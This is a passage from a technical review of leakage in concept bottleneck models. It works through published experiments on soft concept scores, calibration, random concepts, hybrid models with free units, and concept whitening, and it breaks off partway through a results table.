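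This case is unusual because g had no positive examples from which to learn what a four looks like. It would minimize its concept loss by outputting exactly zero for every image. A real network only gets close to zero, and gets closer for some images than for others. These differences don't affect concept accuracy, but f can learn to magnify them. The experiment shows that leakage can occur without a task signal or a relevant concept. It is weaker evidence of how much leakage to expect from concepts that someone would actually choose.

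### Two features and three concepts

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues uses concepts that do occur in the data and are relevant to the task. Each data point has two features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts, with 300 points per concept. About 60% of the points have a positive task label, and the boundary between positive and negative points cuts across the concepts.

They trained the concept predictor first and then gave the label predictor four different kinds of input.

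| Input to the label predictor | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, unbounded outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The concept predictor with unbounded outputs chose the right concept for only 87.0% of the test points, yet its outputs predicted the task 21 percentage points better than the true concepts did.

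Each point now has three numbers instead of two, but a plot of the outputs shows that the points still lie almost on a flat plane, because the concepts exclude one another. Within that plane, they are arranged much like the original data, slightly stretched and bent. The concept predictor matched its outputs to the concepts without discarding the points' positions, so f could draw nearly the same boundary as a model trained on the original features.

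The sigmoid distorted the arrangement more, which made the boundary harder to learn. Changing the output function lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5% with the same data, concepts and task. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating a CBM's accuracy as a measure of how well its concepts explain the task. A biologist might conclude from the small gap between 95.9% and 99.3% that the three concepts account for almost everything, when the true concepts reach only 74.5%.

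### Why a score carries the layout of the data

The last layer of a concept predictor is usually linear. If h is the network's internal description of an image, the logit for concept i is

ℓᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights. The concept's decision surface is the set of points where ℓᵢ = 0, so that the probability is 0.5. The distance from h to this surface is |ℓᵢ| divided by the length of wᵢ. A logit therefore records which side of the surface an image is on and how far away it is. The probability records the same thing on a compressed scale.

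Suppose species A usually appears in the shade and species B in full sun. Both have red wings, but the red is easier to recognise in the sun, so B tends to lie farther from g's decision boundary and gets higher "red wing" scores. The score therefore helps to tell A from B, even though g was trained only to separate red wings from brown ones.

Each concept gives the label predictor f one such coordinate, and many coordinates together can describe an image's position in considerable detail.

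Mahinpei and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that soft outputs necessarily encode the distribution of the data in this way. When the images leave no doubt about the concept, a flexible network can push all red-winged birds towards the same extreme score, so that little of the original layout survives. They themselves report that the amount of leakage depends on the architecture, the output function and the training. But the concept loss does not reward g for erasing the differences between birds that it already classifies correctly with high confidence.

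### Concepts drawn at random

Fours and fives are digits, so their shapes might have a special connection with parity. To rule this out, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced them with concepts that have no meaning. They used MNIST images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, with 500 of each digit in the training set and 500 in the test set.

To make a concept, they gave each pixel a random coefficient between 0 and 1 and used these coefficients to compute a weighted sum of each image's pixel values. They then picked a random threshold between the lowest and highest sums in the training set. An image has the concept if its sum is below the threshold, so each concept divides the space of images with a random hyperplane.

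For each number of concepts, they trained g to predict the concepts and then trained f to predict parity from g's probabilities. For comparison, they trained another label predictor on the zero-or-one concept values. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft predictions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
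| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

The soft predictions were better every time, and their advantage grew with the number of concepts. A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99% accuracy, so the label predictor achieved most of that accuracy with 100 meaningless concepts.

The hard values also did better than chance, probably largely because of how the concepts were constructed. All the coefficients are positive, so every total rises with the amount of ink in the image. Zeros and sixes, the even digits in this set, usually contain more ink than ones and sevens. A random concept therefore roughly tests whether a digit contains little ink, which is a clue to its parity. Adding concepts adds more thresholds, but they mostly measure the same property, which would explain why the hard accuracy levels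 off at 78%.

For this reason, the difference between the columns is better evidence of leakage than the soft accuracy alone. Some of the soft model's accuracy on parity comes from the concepts themselves, but the extra 14 points at 100 concepts come from the exact values of the predictions.

### Calibration does not help

Badly trained concept predictors might explain this leakage. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, the concept should be present in 80% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. Perhaps a calibrated probability would reflect only uncertainty about the concept.

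A small example shows that a task-blind concept predictor can still leak. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of image. The concept is not fully visible in any of them, so each kind has some probability of showing a bird with the concept. The task label depends on the kind of image.

| Kind of image | Probability of the concept | Task label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 |
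| 4 | 0.9 | 0 |

The concept is present in half of all images, because the four probabilities average 0.5. Among the images where it is present, the share with label 1 is (0.1 + 0.8)/(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.45. Where it is absent, the share is (0.9 + 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.55. Someone who knows only the true concept does best by guessing label 0 when it is present and label 1 when it is absent, which is right 55% of the time.

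If g outputs exactly the probabilities in the table, it is perfectly calibrated, and no concept predictor could have a lower expected loss on these images. But g gives each kind of image a different probability, so a label predictor can get every label right by learning that 0.1 and 0.8 mean label 1, while 0.2 and 0.9 mean label 0. The calibrated probability therefore carries one bit of information about the label, while the true concept carries only about 0.007 bits.

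A different concept predictor could avoid this by outputting 0.15 for the first two kinds of image and 0.85 for the other two. It would also be calibrated, since the concept is present in 15% of the images in the first pair and 85% of those in the second. Each pair contains one kind of image with label 1 and one with label 0, so these outputs carry no information about the label. But the average log loss on the concept would be 0.423, compared with 0.413 for the predictor that leaks, so training on the concept loss favours the one that leaks.

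The main flaw in the case for sequential training is that the concept predictor g can leak task information even when it is trained without task labels. The concept loss rewards g for distinguishing any two images in which the concept is not equally likely, whatever else differs between them. If those images also tend to have different task labels, an accurate g will help predict the task.

More data or a larger network would not remove this kind of leakage, because in the example g is already as good as it can be. The leakage disappears only if the image fully determines whether the concept is present. All the probabilities are then 0 or 1, so the ideal g outputs the concept itself.

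### Concept layers built without task labels

The 2021 experiments used small networks and simple data. Many later designs build the concept layer without any task labels, so they offer a larger test.

The label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023 for datasets whose images have no concept labels, uses a form of sequential training. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a network that rates how well a piece of text matches an image, rates every training image against every concept. A concept layer on top of a frozen image network learns to reproduce these ratings, and the class labels have no influence on how it learns. A linear label predictor then learns the classes from the layer's outputs, which are first standardised to have the same average and spread.

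In November 2026, Park applied the shuffled-label test to this design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 892 concepts. Park shuffled the CLIP ratings that the design uses in place of human concept labels. The label-free CBM trained on the shuffled ratings reached 65.3% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for one trained on the correct ratings. A hard CBM fell to 1%, chance accuracy for this dataset.

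When the ratings are unrelated to the images, the concept layer can do no better than output the average rating for every image. In practice, its outputs will still differ slightly between images, as in the parity experiment. Standardisation then enlarges these differences until the outputs vary as much as meaningful ones would, which probably explains why the label predictor performed no worse.

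Label-free CBMs normally discard concepts that the layer cannot reproduce well. Park had to switch off this safeguard for the test because, with shuffled ratings, it would have removed every concept. The test also does not show how much a label-free CBM with correct ratings depends on leakage.

Interventions on normally trained models give some evidence of such dependence. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes and 143 concepts, Park replaced randomly chosen concept outputs with the average output of training images that had the correct concept value. The label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.1% after ten replacements and to 77.8% after fifty. The "correct" values came from CLIP and must include mistakes, but mistakes alone cannot explain the fall, because a hard CBM corrected with the same values improved from 86.8% to 89.3%.

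### How many random directions are enough

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) studies CBMs whose concept layer does not learn. CLIP turns an image and the text of a concept into embeddings, each a list of d numbers, and the concept's score is the similarity between the two. Only the linear label predictor learns from the data, so the task cannot have shaped the concept scores.

They state that if the classes are linearly separable in the embedding, then random concept directions will preserve this separability with high probability once their number is of order d. The case with at least d directions takes only a few lines of algebra. Let C be the matrix whose rows are the concept directions, so that the scores for an image with embedding h are s = Ch. A linear classifier on the embedding computes v · h for some weights v. If the rows of C span all d dimensions, there are weights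 u for which v = Cᵀu, and then

v · h = u · (Ch) = u · s

The label predictor can therefore reproduce any linear classifier on the embedding from the concept scores alone. This holds whatever the concepts mean, as long as their d directions are linearly independent, which random directions almost always are.

Wang and Paschke tested this with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list. Their CLIP model had embeddings of 512 numbers. On CIFAR-10, eight random phrases gave an accuracy of 63.5%, 64 gave 89.8%, and 512 gave 92.6%, compared with 94.6% for a linear classifier on the embedding itself. Most of the accuracy was thus available with 64 phrases, an eighth of the number the algebra requires.

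They also compared random phrases with meaningful concepts. The table uses the results for LaBo, an earlier design in which a language model writes the concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | Meaningful concepts | Embedding itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| Birds, 200 species | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
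| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

On ImageNet photographs, where there were more concepts than dimensions, the choice of concepts made practically no difference to accuracy. It mattered more for the bird photographs, where there were fewer concepts than dimensions and the classes are harder to tell apart. Accuracy there was 13 points higher with meaningful concepts than with random phrases, though the model using random phrases still identified more than half of the birds correctly from among 200 species.

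These results show that a linear label predictor can reach high accuracy without meaningful concepts, even when the concept layer has had no training. They don't measure leakage directly, because a random phrase has no true value for a bird photograph against which to compare its score. They also suggest why label-free CBMs did so well on shuffled ratings. Common CLIP models have embeddings of 512 or 768 numbers, and a layer with 892 outputs could preserve everything in them.

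Wang and Paschke propose splitting the concepts among the nodes of a decision tree, so that each decision uses only a few of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.8% to 76.0% when 64 random phrases were spread over four nodes, but returned to 88.9% with 64 phrases at each node. Using few concepts therefore limits how much information gets through, but the limit disappears as designers add concepts to cover a harder task.

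### Concept labels that depend on the class

In some datasets, g learns about the task even without the task loss. Margeloiu and colleagues note that the concept labels in the bird dataset describe the species, not the individual photograph. All training images of a species have the same 112 labels, even images where a branch hides the legs.

A concept predictor can do well on such labels by identifying the species and predicting its attributes from that. If the legs are not visible in the image, it can get their colour right only by identifying the species. The concept loss then directly rewards g for encoding the species. Sequential training does not remove this incentive, because the concept labels themselves contain information about the task.

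Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, to see which parts of a photograph affected each concept. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird in both a joint and an independent model. For "leg colour", they did not highlight the legs. One would expect these results from a network that recognises species, but they are weak evidence because Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods may not work well on concept bottlenecks.

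The x-ray findings describe individual images, so two knees with the same severity grade can have different concept labels. The small advantage of the sequential x-ray models therefore cannot come from labels copied from the class.

### The label predictor's part

Sequential training removes one cause of leakage. Because g receives no gradient from the task loss, it isn't trained to encode the label or adapt to the weaknesses of f. On the x-rays, this reduced the advantage over the true concept from 0.22 to 0.05. But g's outputs still carry information beyond the concepts, and f is trained on those outputs. If the extra information lowers the task loss, f will learn to use it.

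With the same concept predictor g, accuracy on the four kinds of image depends on how the label predictor is trained. An independent label predictor learns from the true concept that label 1 is slightly more common when the concept is absent. If it applies this rule to g's probabilities, it predicts 1 for the two outputs below 0.5 and 0 for the two above, and is right for only two of the four kinds. A sequential label predictor limited to a single threshold will place it between 0.1 and 0.2 and be right for three kinds, and a more flexible one will be right for all four.

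A sequential label predictor can also benefit from g's outputs without leakage, by learning how reliable each output is and giving less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. An independent label predictor cannot learn this, which is one reason why independent training often lowers accuracy somewhat. In the single-concept x-ray models, the difference between 0.68 and 0.64 may include both leakage and this reweighting.

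Independent training is therefore the better choice for someone who wants the label predictor's weights to reflect the concepts, as Margeloiu and colleagues concluded. But it doesn't remove the extra information from the concept outputs. That requires changing what g passes on, for example by rounding its outputs.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a warning sign. If a label predictor does much better with soft concept predictions than with hard concept values, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, as "is 4" and "is 5" were to parity. Or they may be relevant but too coarse, and an expert could divide them into more useful ones.

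## Extra unsupervised dimensions: why spare room does not keep the concepts pure

When the concept set is incomplete, a jointly trained CBM can encode the missing information in its labelled units. For example, the wing score may also encode leg colour. Unsupervised dimensions, or free units, are meant to prevent this by providing a separate place to encode leg colour. A model with both labelled and free units is called a hybrid CBM.

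Adding unsupervised dimensions assumes that missing information causes leakage, which experiments support. The remedy fails because it also assumes, wrongly, that this information will move into the extra units instead of leaking into the labelled ones.

### Removing concepts on purpose

Parisini and colleagues trained soft CBMs on five datasets, first with all the concepts and then with some removed. Besides their three synthetic datasets, they used the bird photographs and HAM10K, a collection of skin lesion images with 18 labelled features, where the task is to tell benign from malignant lesions. The last two columns show the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts.

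| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy, all concepts | Accuracy, concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| Birds | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

Models with missing concepts leaked more than models with all the concepts in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered low, intermediate and high λ on each dataset. At low λ, the models with missing concepts were about as accurate as the others, so leakage made up for nearly everything the missing concepts would have supplied. At high λ, their accuracy fell.

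This is good evidence that missing concepts cause leakage. It also shows that a larger λ is an unattractive fix for an incomplete concept set, because the model then predicts less accurately than the image would allow.

### When the label predictor is too simple

Leakage also increases when the label predictor is too simple, even if no concept is missing, as in the 3dshapes models with altered labels. Parisini and colleagues also added non-linear terms to the labels of TabularToy and dSprites. Linear predictors trained on the true concepts then reached 68.7% and 80.7%, respectively. Across the three datasets, CBMs with linear label predictors leaked more on the new labels in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not offset the difference.

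The TabularToy part of this experiment is doubtful. As printed, the new label is positive when the third concept and at least one of the other two are present. A linear predictor can compute this exactly by giving the third concept a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, then predicting positive when the sum reaches 3. The 68.7% must therefore have another cause, perhaps a misprinted formula or incomplete training. Without TabularToy, at least four of the remaining six comparisons still show more leakage.

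Free units can help with this problem too, but in an awkward way. One test task in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) has two concepts, and the label is positive when exactly one is present. A linear predictor given the true concepts can get at most three of the four combinations right. Hybrid CBMs with a linear label predictor did much better than ordinary CBMs on tasks of this kind. Since the concept set is complete, the free units must have supplied some combination of the two concepts, or the label itself. If a user then corrects one concept, the information in the free units does not change.

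Missing concepts and an overly simple label predictor are easy to confuse, because both reduce task accuracy and increase leakage. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If the linear predictor fails but a more flexible one succeeds, the concepts were sufficient and the designer needs a better label predictor, not free units. If even very flexible predictors fail, the concept set is probably incomplete.

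### Free units can learn only from the task

In sequential training, only the concept loss trains g. This loss has a term for each labelled concept but none for a free unit, so it provides no gradient for the free unit's own output weights, and the unit would remain an arbitrary mixture of image features. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore used joint training for their models with free units.

A designer could instead train the labelled units first, freeze them, and then train the free units together with the label predictor. The task loss would then not affect the labelled units, but they would still have the leakage that occurs even when they are trained without the task, and the free units could still duplicate the concepts.

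Training the concept predictor without the task loss partially protects against leakage, and plain joint training loses that protection. Switching to joint training with extra unsupervised dimensions would be worthwhile only if those dimensions removed at least as much leakage as the task loss adds.

### A task with one concept missing

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the remedy on a small artificial task. They drew three numbers, x, y and z, independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is positive if at least two of the numbers are.

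The model receives seven features computed from these numbers: sin(w) + w and cos(w) + w for each number w, and the sum of the three squares. Because sin(w) + w is positive exactly when w is, the features fully determine every concept. An ideal concept predictor could therefore output exact zeros and ones, so unlike in the calibration example, uncertainty about the concepts cannot explain the leakage.

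They compared three jointly trained CBMs:

- M1 has three labelled units, for x, y and z.
- M2 has two labelled units, for x and y.
- M3 has the same two labelled units and one free unit.

A label predictor that knows only the signs of x and y can do no better than 75% accuracy. Half the time the two signs agree, and that settles the label. The other half of the time, the sign of z decides, and the predictor can only guess:

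½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

Its AUC has a similar limit. Half of the points with a positive label have two positive signs among x and y, and the other half have one of each. Half of the points with a negative label have one of each, and the other half have two negative signs. If someone picks one positive and one negative point at random, the predictor ranks them correctly unless both have mixed signs. That happens a quarter of the time and counts as half a success, so

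AUC = ¾ + ¼ × ½ = 0.875

A network trained on the true concepts for x and y reached exactly these values. The paper's appendix also gives a maximum accuracy of about 83%, which is wrong because z determines the outcome in half of the cases, not the third used in the calculation.

M2 nevertheless reached an AUC of 0.999. It has no unit for z, so the information about z must have passed through the units for x and y.

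### How much the free unit helped

Mahinpei and colleagues tested what each unit contained by using its output directly as a score for each concept and computing the AUC. The three concepts are independent, so a pure unit would have an AUC close to 1 for its own concept and close to 0.5 for the other two. All the results below are for λ = 0.1, which generally gave the best balance between concept and task accuracy.

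| Model | Unit | AUC for x | AUC for y | AUC for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | x | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| M1 | y | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| M1 | z | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| M2 | x | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| M2 | y | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| M3 | x | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| M3 | y | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| M3 | free | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

An AUC of 0.75 for z indicates heavy leakage, because it is about as high as a labelled unit can score. Suppose the x unit ranks every point with positive x above every point with negative x. If we pair a positive-z point with a negative-z point, then in a quarter of such pairs the positive-z point has negative x and the negative-z point has positive x. The unit ranks the negative-z point higher in those pairs, whatever else it encodes, so its AUC for z cannot exceed 0.75. M2's units rank their own concepts slightly less than perfectly, so their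 limit is a little higher, but they evidently carried nearly all the information about the sign of z.

By the same reasoning, M3's scores mean that, among points with the same sign of x, its x unit ranked a point with positive z above one with negative z about 86% of the time. The figure was about 78% for M1 and would be 50% for a unit without leakage.

The free unit reduced average leakage about z in the two labelled units from about 0.75 in M2 to 0.69 in M3, compared with 0.65 in M1. This removed more than half of M2's excess over M1, but only about a quarter of the gap between M2 and 0.5, the level that indicates no leakage. M3's labelled units also regained the little accuracy M2's had lost, predicting their own concepts almost perfectly, and they leaked slightly less about each other than M2's did.

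M1 shows that under joint training, units can be impure even when the concepts are complete. Some of its leakage may be information about the label. A unit that encoded only its own concept and the label would have an AUC of 0.625 for each of the other concepts, which is close to the values for M1. In M3, however, the labelled units scored clearly higher for the missing concept, z, than for each other's concepts. Label information alone would raise both scores equally, so these units must also have carried other information about z.

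The result for the free unit is harder to interpret because nothing determines which direction of its output should mean "positive". Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from its AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 that the unit did not consistently align with z. However, if a unit's output is high whenever z is negative, its AUC is near 0, and the label predictor can use it just as well as a unit with an AUC near 1. An average near 0.5 with a small spread would mean that the unit rarely encoded z. If the ± 0.4 is a standard deviation, the AUC must have been far from 0.5 in many runs. The free unit probably encoded z in some runs, sometimes with the sign reversed, and something else in others.

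The labelled units' AUCs for z varied much less, with spreads of 0.02 and 0.005, so these units leaked about the same amount whatever the free unit contained. They still carried information about z even though the free unit was available to encode it in every run.

This leakage also distorted the apparent importance of the concepts. The three concepts matter equally in the true rule, but Mahinpei and colleagues report that x appeared more important in the learned label predictors than it really is.

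### Why the missing concept does not stay in the free unit

The training loss for M3 shows why. If ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the labelled units and u is the free one, the loss for each example is

L_Y(f(ĉ₁, ĉ₂, u), label) + λ[L_C(ĉ₁, x₊) + L_C(ĉ₂, y₊)]

where x₊ and y₊ are the true concepts. The free unit appears only in the task loss. That term is low if the label predictor can work out the label, and it doesn't matter which unit supplies which part of the answer.

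The loss is close to zero in the intended solution, where u contains the sign of z, and ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ contain only the concepts. But u could also contain the label itself. The task loss would be just as low, and the labelled units could be perfectly accurate, but the label predictor could ignore them. In the bird task, a free unit could encode all eight forms of bird instead of leg colour alone.

The concept loss also does little to remove information about z from the labelled units. For a yes-or-no concept, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logit is the predicted probability minus the true value. If a concept is present and its predicted probability is 0.98, the gradient is only −0.02, and a λ of 0.1 reduces it to −0.002. Early in training, the task loss can push information about z into all three units, and once the concept predictions are accurate, little gradient remains to remove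 it from the labelled ones. This probably explains why M3's labelled units leaked so consistently.

Free units therefore make leakage unnecessary, but they do not penalize it. Later designs add penalties that separate the free units from the concepts, or place a side channel next to hard concepts, but a plain hybrid CBM has neither.

### CBM-AUC

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, applied the idea to large images in a model called CBM-AUC. They argued for a wider bottleneck to improve accuracy, not to reduce leakage, which they did not measure. They wanted to stop the number of concept labels from limiting the bottleneck's width. Sinha and Zhang credit them with the theory that lack of room causes leakage, but list CBM-AUC among the designs that do not solve leakage.

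CBM-AUC combines a CBM with a self-explaining neural network, an earlier design that learns concepts without labels. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the concepts:

f(x) = θ(x) · c(x)

Here c(x) contains both labelled and unlabelled concepts. A separate part of the network computes the weights θ(x) from the image, whereas an ordinary linear label predictor uses fixed weights.

This creates a second route around the concepts, because the weights could carry information about the label even if every labelled unit were pure. One loss term encourages the weights to stay stable under small changes in the concepts, but it does not prevent them from carrying that information.

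Another term trains a discriminator, a small network that learns to predict whether a list of concept values and a set of image features come from the same picture. The concept layer is trained with it, so the term rewards concept values that help identify their image. Sawada and Nakamura apply the term to all the concepts, including the labelled ones, so it further encourages the labelled units to carry information about the image beyond their concepts.

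The design did improve accuracy. Sawada and Nakamura compared it on the bird photographs with a joint CBM and with a modified self-explaining network that received no concept labels.

| Model | Labelled units | Free units | Task error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 112 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Self-explaining network | 0 | 256 | 0.191 | 0.053 |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 16 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
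| CBM-AUC | 112 | 144 | 0.177 | 0.028 |

The self-explaining network had no unit assigned to any particular concept, so its concept error was measured with a linear probe. CBM-AUC's slightly lower concept error fits the toy task result, where the labelled units predicted their own concepts better once a free unit was available, but concept error does not measure purity.

Sawada and Nakamura also ran the model on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 concepts such as "traffic light is green" and four possible actions. The average F1 score for the actions, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.658, compared with 0.610 for the CBM. Saliency maps for one unlabelled concept highlighted traffic signs, signals and the cars in front. They describe such concepts as entangled sets of ideas that people would normally separate.

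Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether free units learn missing concepts. They replaced randomly chosen labelled concepts in the bird model with free units, keeping the bottleneck at 112 units. For every original concept, they then found the unit most strongly correlated with it. As they removed more labels, this correlation fell about as much in CBM-AUC as in an ordinary CBM. Yet CBM-AUC's task error hardly changed, while the CBM's rose considerably.

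The free units were evidently useful, but individual units did not correspond to individual removed concepts. Some units may have encoded mixtures of those concepts, which this measure would largely miss. Either way, a biologist could not assume that a free unit represented the concept whose label had been removed.

### Corrections that change very little

Free units can also make the concepts irrelevant to the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared hybrid CBMs with ordinary CBMs and with CEMs, which use a vector for each concept. They tested the models on the bird photographs with all 112 concepts and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. For CelebA, they defined 256 classes from eight yes-or-no attributes and gave the models labels for only six of the attributes, so even perfect predictions of those six left four possible classes for each face.

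The hybrids had 15 free units for every labelled one, so that they matched the CEMs in size. That came to 1,680 free units for the bird dataset and 90 for the face dataset.

The hybrids were highly accurate without corrections, but correcting their concepts had "little effect", and after several corrections even ordinary CBMs were more accurate. Passing on logits instead of probabilities did not change the results. Correcting random concepts during training, which made CEMs much more responsive to corrections, did not help the hybrids.

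Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also deliberately corrected concepts to false values. The CEMs became less accurate as these errors accumulated, but the hybrids' accuracy barely changed. A model that relied on its concepts should get worse when they are wrong, so this result suggests that the hybrids predicted mostly from their free units.

In a linear label predictor, the score for a species is a weighted sum of the labelled and free units. Correcting "red wing" from 0.3 to 1 adds 0.7 times its weight to the score. If the free units already put another species ahead by more than this, the correction cannot change the prediction. The free units have no names, so a user cannot correct them.

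Poor intervention results do not prove that the labelled units leak, since pure units with too little weight could produce the same results. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also report that hybrids had the lowest concept alignment scores, up to 25% below those of CEMs. The score is computed by grouping images with similar representations and measuring whether the images in each group match on a concept. For the hybrids, they combined each labelled unit with all the free units before grouping the images, so a low score is to be expected and is little evidence about the labelled unit alone.

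They also trained a hybrid and a CEM on the birds with only 28 of the 112 concepts labelled, then used each bottleneck to predict the other 84 with a simple linear model. The average accuracy was 91.8% for the hybrid and 94.3% for the CEM. The hybrid's bottleneck therefore contained much of the missing information, though the concept labels are imbalanced, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

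*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) gives further evidence of this bypassing, using hybrid models that also have a route around the concepts. Rounding the concept predictions to zero or one substantially lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CBM on the bird photographs, but barely affected the hybrids. Rounding removes most of the leaked information from concept scores, so the hybrids did not depend on that information, and in this limited sense the extra route worked as intended. But on artificial images whose concepts were useless for the task, the hybrids did as well as a standard network, which suggests that they could also learn to bypass the concepts altogether.

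Letting image information bypass the concepts causes a further problem when the image is poor. A user who can see that a blurred bird has red wings can correct the wing unit, but the free units still depend on the blurred image. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 that found that models with such a bypass perform significantly worse on noisy inputs.

Parisini and colleagues warn that a hybrid that relies too heavily on its free units becomes equivalent to an ordinary network without concepts. The number of free units seems to matter. In experiments published in 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga found that hybrids with few free units responded well to concept corrections on a bird task with only 22 labelled concepts. Hybrids with many free units did not respond when trained only on the usual joint loss, but did when training also included a loss for predictions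 made with corrected concepts.

The weights of one such large hybrid, with 500 free units, show the same problem. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga identified the five units with the largest weights in the hybrid and in an independent CBM. On average, the two models shared only two of these units, whereas two independent CBMs with different random starting weights shared between four and five.

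A designer may not need that many free units to gain accuracy. In CBM-AUC, 16 free units gave nearly three quarters of the accuracy improvement that 144 gave. Sawada and Nakamura did not test interventions, so it is unknown whether the smaller version would also have responded better to corrections.

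## Concept whitening: why uncorrelated axes still share information

Concept whitening (CW) takes one existing layer of a network and, without adding units, removes the correlations between its channels and rotates the axes so that some of them line up with named concepts. Uncorrelated axes can still carry information about one another, so CW does not in general prevent leakage between concepts. When the concepts are correlated, whitening can even create leakage in a layer that had none, because it has to mix the concepts to make the axes uncorrelated.

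### From channels to concept axes

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) presents the method for image networks. A hidden layer has d channels. Each channel applies a learned filter across the image and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. The layer therefore has a list z of d numbers at each position, one per channel.

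Many networks pass these numbers through batch normalisation, which standardises each channel separately and leaves the correlations between channels in place. Concept whitening replaces one such layer and works in three steps:

1. Centring: subtract μ, the average of z over all images and positions.
2. Whitening: multiply by a matrix W for which WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Every channel then has a variance of 1, and every pair of channels has a correlation of zero.
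3. Rotation: multiply by Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ = I), which turns the axes without stretching them.

The output is QᵀW(z − μ). The rotation Q can be chosen freely because the same data have infinitely many whitening matrices, which differ from one another only by a rotation (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015, *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*). Chen and colleagues use this freedom to assign axes to concepts.

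To choose Q, a user supplies example images for each concept. These can come from a separate dataset, so the images for the main task need no concept labels. Let qⱼ be column j of Q, the axis assigned to concept j. The method looks for the Q that maximises

Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · W(z − μ) over the examples of concept j)

while keeping all the axes at right angles. This sum contains only images that show the concept in question. It has no term that lowers the "red wing" axis's response to hooked beaks, so any separation between the concepts has to come from the whitening and the right angles.

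### Training in turns

Chen and colleagues train the ordinary layers on the task while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches of images, they hold everything else fixed and update Q with the concept examples, using a formula called the Cayley transform that keeps Q orthogonal. During training, μ and W come from the current batch. Once the model is trained, they come from a running average.

The concept examples therefore only rotate the axes, whereas in a CBM the concept loss trains the whole concept predictor. If no direction in the layer separates hooked beaks from straight ones, rotation cannot create one. The task loss trains the filters, and nothing prevents this training from encoding species information along an axis named after a concept.

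Most axes are not assigned a concept. In one of their networks, Chen and colleagues aligned at most nine of the whitened layer's 512 channels with concepts at a time. The remaining channels resemble the free units of a hybrid CBM, and the next layer receives all of them.

Concept whitening also removes no information from the layer as a whole and can only move it between axes. W and Q are both invertible, so a later layer could recover the original channels exactly.

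### One number for each feature map

Aligning an axis with "red wing" requires a single score per image, but a channel produces a grid of numbers. Chen and colleagues tried reducing the grid to its average, its maximum, the average of its positive values, or its max-pool-mean, which is the average of the largest value in each small block of the grid.

They chose max-pool-mean because it worked in both early and late layers. With the plain average, the "person" axis in the 16th layer had an AUC of 0.918 for recognising people, compared with 0.966 for max-pool-mean. With the maximum, the "airplane" axis in the second layer had an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.818 for max-pool-mean. An average can dilute the signal from an object that fills a small part of the picture, while a maximum misses colours and textures that extend across the whole picture.

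The method needs this score only to align and evaluate the axes. The layers that follow still receive the full grid.

### Accuracy and separation in the original experiments

Chen and colleagues started from networks already trained on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They replaced one batch normalisation layer and trained for one more pass through the data. The concept examples were objects cropped from MS COCO, a set of photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object, and each run used three of those kinds. The table gives the share of scenes classified correctly.

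| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
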